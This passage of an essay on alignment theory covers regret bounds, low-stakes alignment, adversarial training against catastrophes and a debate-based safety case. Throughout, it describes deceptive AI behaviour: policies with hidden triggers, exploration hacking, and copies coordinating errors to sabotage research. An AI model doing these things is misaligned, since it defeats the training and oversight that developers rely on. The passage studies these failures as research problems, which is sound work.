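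5. A penalty on computation might exclude hypotheses that simulate whole galaxies. A short, fast program could still reason abstractly about the chance that Earth is one of the copies.

Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about the fourth repair. One commenter divided the problem into two tiers. The first is to give the correct hypothesis a posterior weight comparable to that of the malicious ones, and the second is to act well when the hypotheses disagree. Another compared the second tier to KWIK learning.

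This division explains why error bounds alone couldn't complete MIRI's plan. A learner that makes a query whenever its hypotheses disagree handles the second tier, but the number of queries it makes depends on how well someone has handled the first.

### Low-stakes alignment

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano described a case in which neither tier has to be solved in advance. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only about the average over a long period. If an AI system starts to behave badly in such a situation, its owner collects new data and retrains it before anything irreversible happens. Christiano wanted to separate the search for a good training objective from the problem of making a system pursue that objective in every situation.

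The formal version uses two numbers. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the AI gives output $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned model makes every later decision. Then $\rho$ is the largest difference that one output can make to this utility. The latency $k$ measures how far training lags behind, so that the decision at step $t+k$ can draw on all data up to step $t$. The goal is that over $T$ decisions, total utility falls short of an aligned model's by at most an amount on the order of

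$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

To see why continued training could achieve this, start with a run in which an aligned model makes every decision, then replace its decisions one at a time with those the AI really makes. Call the aligned decision $y_t^*$ and the AI's decision $y_t$. The utility after one replacement is the starting point for the next, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$. The intermediate terms therefore cancel:

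$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\bigr)$$

The left side is the total loss from using the AI instead of the aligned model. The right side is the AI's regret in an ordinary online learning problem where $U_t$ is the score. Each decision's score includes its effects on the future, so losses that arrive later are still counted. For convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum, gradient descent keeps this regret within the required limit.

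Suppose an AI assigns parcels to shelves in a warehouse. A bad choice costs at most £10, and training lags 100 decisions behind. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million decisions is £10 × 100 × √1,000,000, or £1 million, a tenth of what a million bad choices could cost. After 100 million decisions it is £10 million, or 1% of the largest possible loss. Even if nobody knows beforehand what will trigger a deceptive policy, it can misplace only about 100 parcels before training responds, which costs at most about £1,000.

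If the AI instead controls the gate, one wrong decision can cost £10 million, the value of everything in the warehouse. Even with a latency of one decision, the bound over 10,000 nights is £1 billion, a hundred times the most the owner can lose. Retraining after a theft doesn't recover the goods. Christiano's definition excludes this case, as well as other high-stakes settings where the first bad decision could disable retraining.

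The argument has gaps even when stakes are low. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the theorem about gradient descent doesn't apply. Christiano expected a similar bound relative to the best model that training can find, partly because any satisfactory alignment method must already make an aligned model about as easy to find as an unaligned one. This is a heuristic, and he said he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it. Nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly either, because the effects of a decision may take years to appear. He meant to isolate the problem of finding a usable substitute.

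Low-stakes situations can also be unsafe. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps. Things can still deteriorate gradually there if people can't understand the steps. A later reviewer of his post considered the low-stakes problem mostly solved, which seems premature because that conclusion depends on having an objective that remains reliable when people can't judge the AI's work.

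### Rehearsing catastrophes

Christiano had already considered the high-stakes case in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). A single catastrophe counts as complete failure, however well the system otherwise performs. The learner can't ask for help while it acts, but beforehand an oracle can judge whether any imagined transcript of observations and actions is catastrophic, meaning that the learner made a terrible decision in a plausible situation.

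With unlimited use of the oracle, one can harden any competent online learner against catastrophes. Before each episode, the procedure runs the learner in every possible environment. Whenever a run produces a catastrophe, the procedure adds the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. Catastrophes can still happen, but only in these trial runs, and their number is at most the time the learner needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

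An exhaustive search is impractical because even 100 yes-or-no observations can occur in about $10^{30}$ ways. It would include the factors of RSA-2048, Hubinger's example of a trigger that testers can't produce, but no practical search would. The post therefore suggests adversarial training, in which a second AI tries to invent situations that cause a catastrophe. If the second AI fails $N$ times in a row, the real episode begins, in the hope that nothing in it will cause a catastrophe either.

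A commenter pointed out that the model assumes some policy is safe whatever the environment does. If the oracle judged only outcomes, a sufficiently hostile environment could produce a catastrophe regardless of what the learner did. The oracle must therefore judge the learner's decisions, which is harder when the learner has more information than the oracle.

By 2018, Christiano thought worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that it might be impossible to align systems built with existing methods. In his hypothetical example, finding the $N$th kind of failure takes $2^N$ seconds, so a thousand times more computing power would uncover only about ten more kinds. He hoped to address the problem by combining adversarial training, formal verification and looking inside the model. His earlier lists of approaches had also included Bayesian neural networks, the approach closest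 to the mixtures in the theorems, but he dropped them because he had become too pessimistic about them.

### Demski's and Kosoy's programmes

Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) set out plans for a formal theory of inner alignment. He saw the core problem as the lack of any argument that rules out misaligned mesa-optimizers, even where one might expect a proof. He thought too many researchers were trying to refute particular stories about how deception might arise, but blocking one story doesn't show that the system is safe.

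He listed several properties that a theorem could establish, including ordinary accuracy on new inputs and accuracy weighted by importance. Weighting by importance would also limit rare errors at critical moments. Hutter's bound for general losses weights errors in this way, but it is too loose to rule out a single catastrophe. Limits on computing time may not help either, because a deceptive program that has to crack a password before it can do harm can spread the work over a long deployment.

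Some learners answer only when their hypotheses agree and otherwise ask for help. Deceptive hypotheses could use the timing of these requests to influence the world, which looked to Demski like "the deal-breaker" for this approach. John Wentworth objected to calling deceptive hypotheses in a prior an inner alignment problem, because an objective has no definite meaning without its data and prior. Christiano's definition refers only to stakes, so it avoids this dispute.

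The 2023 version of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda still centres on regret bounds and aims to weaken their assumptions. *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 list of research priorities, adopts two of the agenda's aims. One is a computable simplicity prior for which the time needed to plan optimally and to calculate regret grows only polynomially with the length of a hypothesis. Proofs could then apply to real systems instead of idealized ones like Solomonoff's mixture.

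The other aim is a regret bound for environments that contain traps and that may not match any hypothesis in the learner's class. Kosoy's delegative learning handled traps, but only if the true hypothesis was in that class. UK AISI suggests password-guessing games as a test. These games are hard because some policy in the comparison class may contain the password, while the learner can find it only by guessing.

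### Online training in a safety case

A safety case lays out the argument and evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It then sends out a paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

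Training uses debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a simulated human judge and the winner gets the reward. The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better with a different policy.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system errs in at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. In deployment, further online training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit $\varepsilon$.
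4. A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The online guarantee supports the third claim. Debates evaluate every action, and the developers retrain the agent every $k$ steps. Christiano's bound assumed a perfect objective, but debate sometimes rewards the wrong answer, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term:

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon'\,T$$

With the parcel figures and $\varepsilon' = 1\%$, the two terms are:

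| Decisions | Loss while learning | Loss from wrong rewards | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | £1 million | £0.1 million | £10 million |
| 100 million | £10 million | £10 million | £1 billion |
| 10 billion | £100 million | £1 billion | £100 billion |

In the long run the second term dominates, and no amount of further training on the same reward reduces it.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it can. They then ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research, and whether the agent could take that many in one run. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions, a run has 10,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%. The average run then has ten bad actions, but over 1,000 runs the same rate permits 10,000, which could all fall in one run. Retraining would interrupt only the errors that debate catches.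 The resets are meant to stop the agent from coordinating its errors across runs, though Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

As a separate check, the final paper must pass several debates. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false claim, five debates would all miss it once in 100,000 times. But a false claim that exploits a fixed bias in the judge could pass all five every time.

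The first claim faces a problem called exploration hacking. A model might avoid trying some high-reward strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues say there is no reliable way to rule this out, which they call a major gap, and they don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques. In a later online exchange, Buhl, writing as Marie_DB, agreed that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part.

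In high-stakes settings, the third and fourth claims fail. Buhl and colleagues hope to apply something like online training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, and to search for situations in which the model would behave badly. The second idea resembles the rehearsals in *Learning with catastrophes* and has the same search problem. The safety argument for Scientist AI relies on dangerous networks being rare rather than on online guarantees.

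### What funders have asked for

Some of these gaps led to calls for research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund, launched in 2025, that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. According to UK AISI, the fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions, and learning theory was among the fields funded. The fund was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

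The institute's list of priorities describes online training as a partial solution, because an average-case regret bound still permits individual errors. The list includes research on how to maintain the error rate $\varepsilon$ in deployment, how to restrict what a system can do when it errs, and how to let an agent abstain from unsafe questions while its total regret stays bounded. If nobody answers the questions an agent declines, the hardest ones drop out of the training data, and the agent never learns to handle them. KWIK learning avoids this problem because a human answers every question the learner declines.
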